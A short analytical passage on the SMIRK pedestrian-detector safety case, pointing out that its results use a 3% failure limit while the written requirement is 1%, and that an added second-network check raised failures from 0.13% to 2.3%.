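When a component can't meet a requirement, the person who accepted the risk should decide what to do. SMIRK's documents show how a limit can change without such a decision. The written requirement is that in 99% of five-image sequences, the detector must not miss a pedestrian more than once, so 1% may fail. The table of results uses a limit of 3%, and Borg and colleagues don't explain the difference.

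In the independent tests, adding the second network's check raised the share of failed sequences from 0.13% to 2.3%, because the check also rejected real pedestrians. The combined system therefore met the 3% limit but not the original 1% limit.
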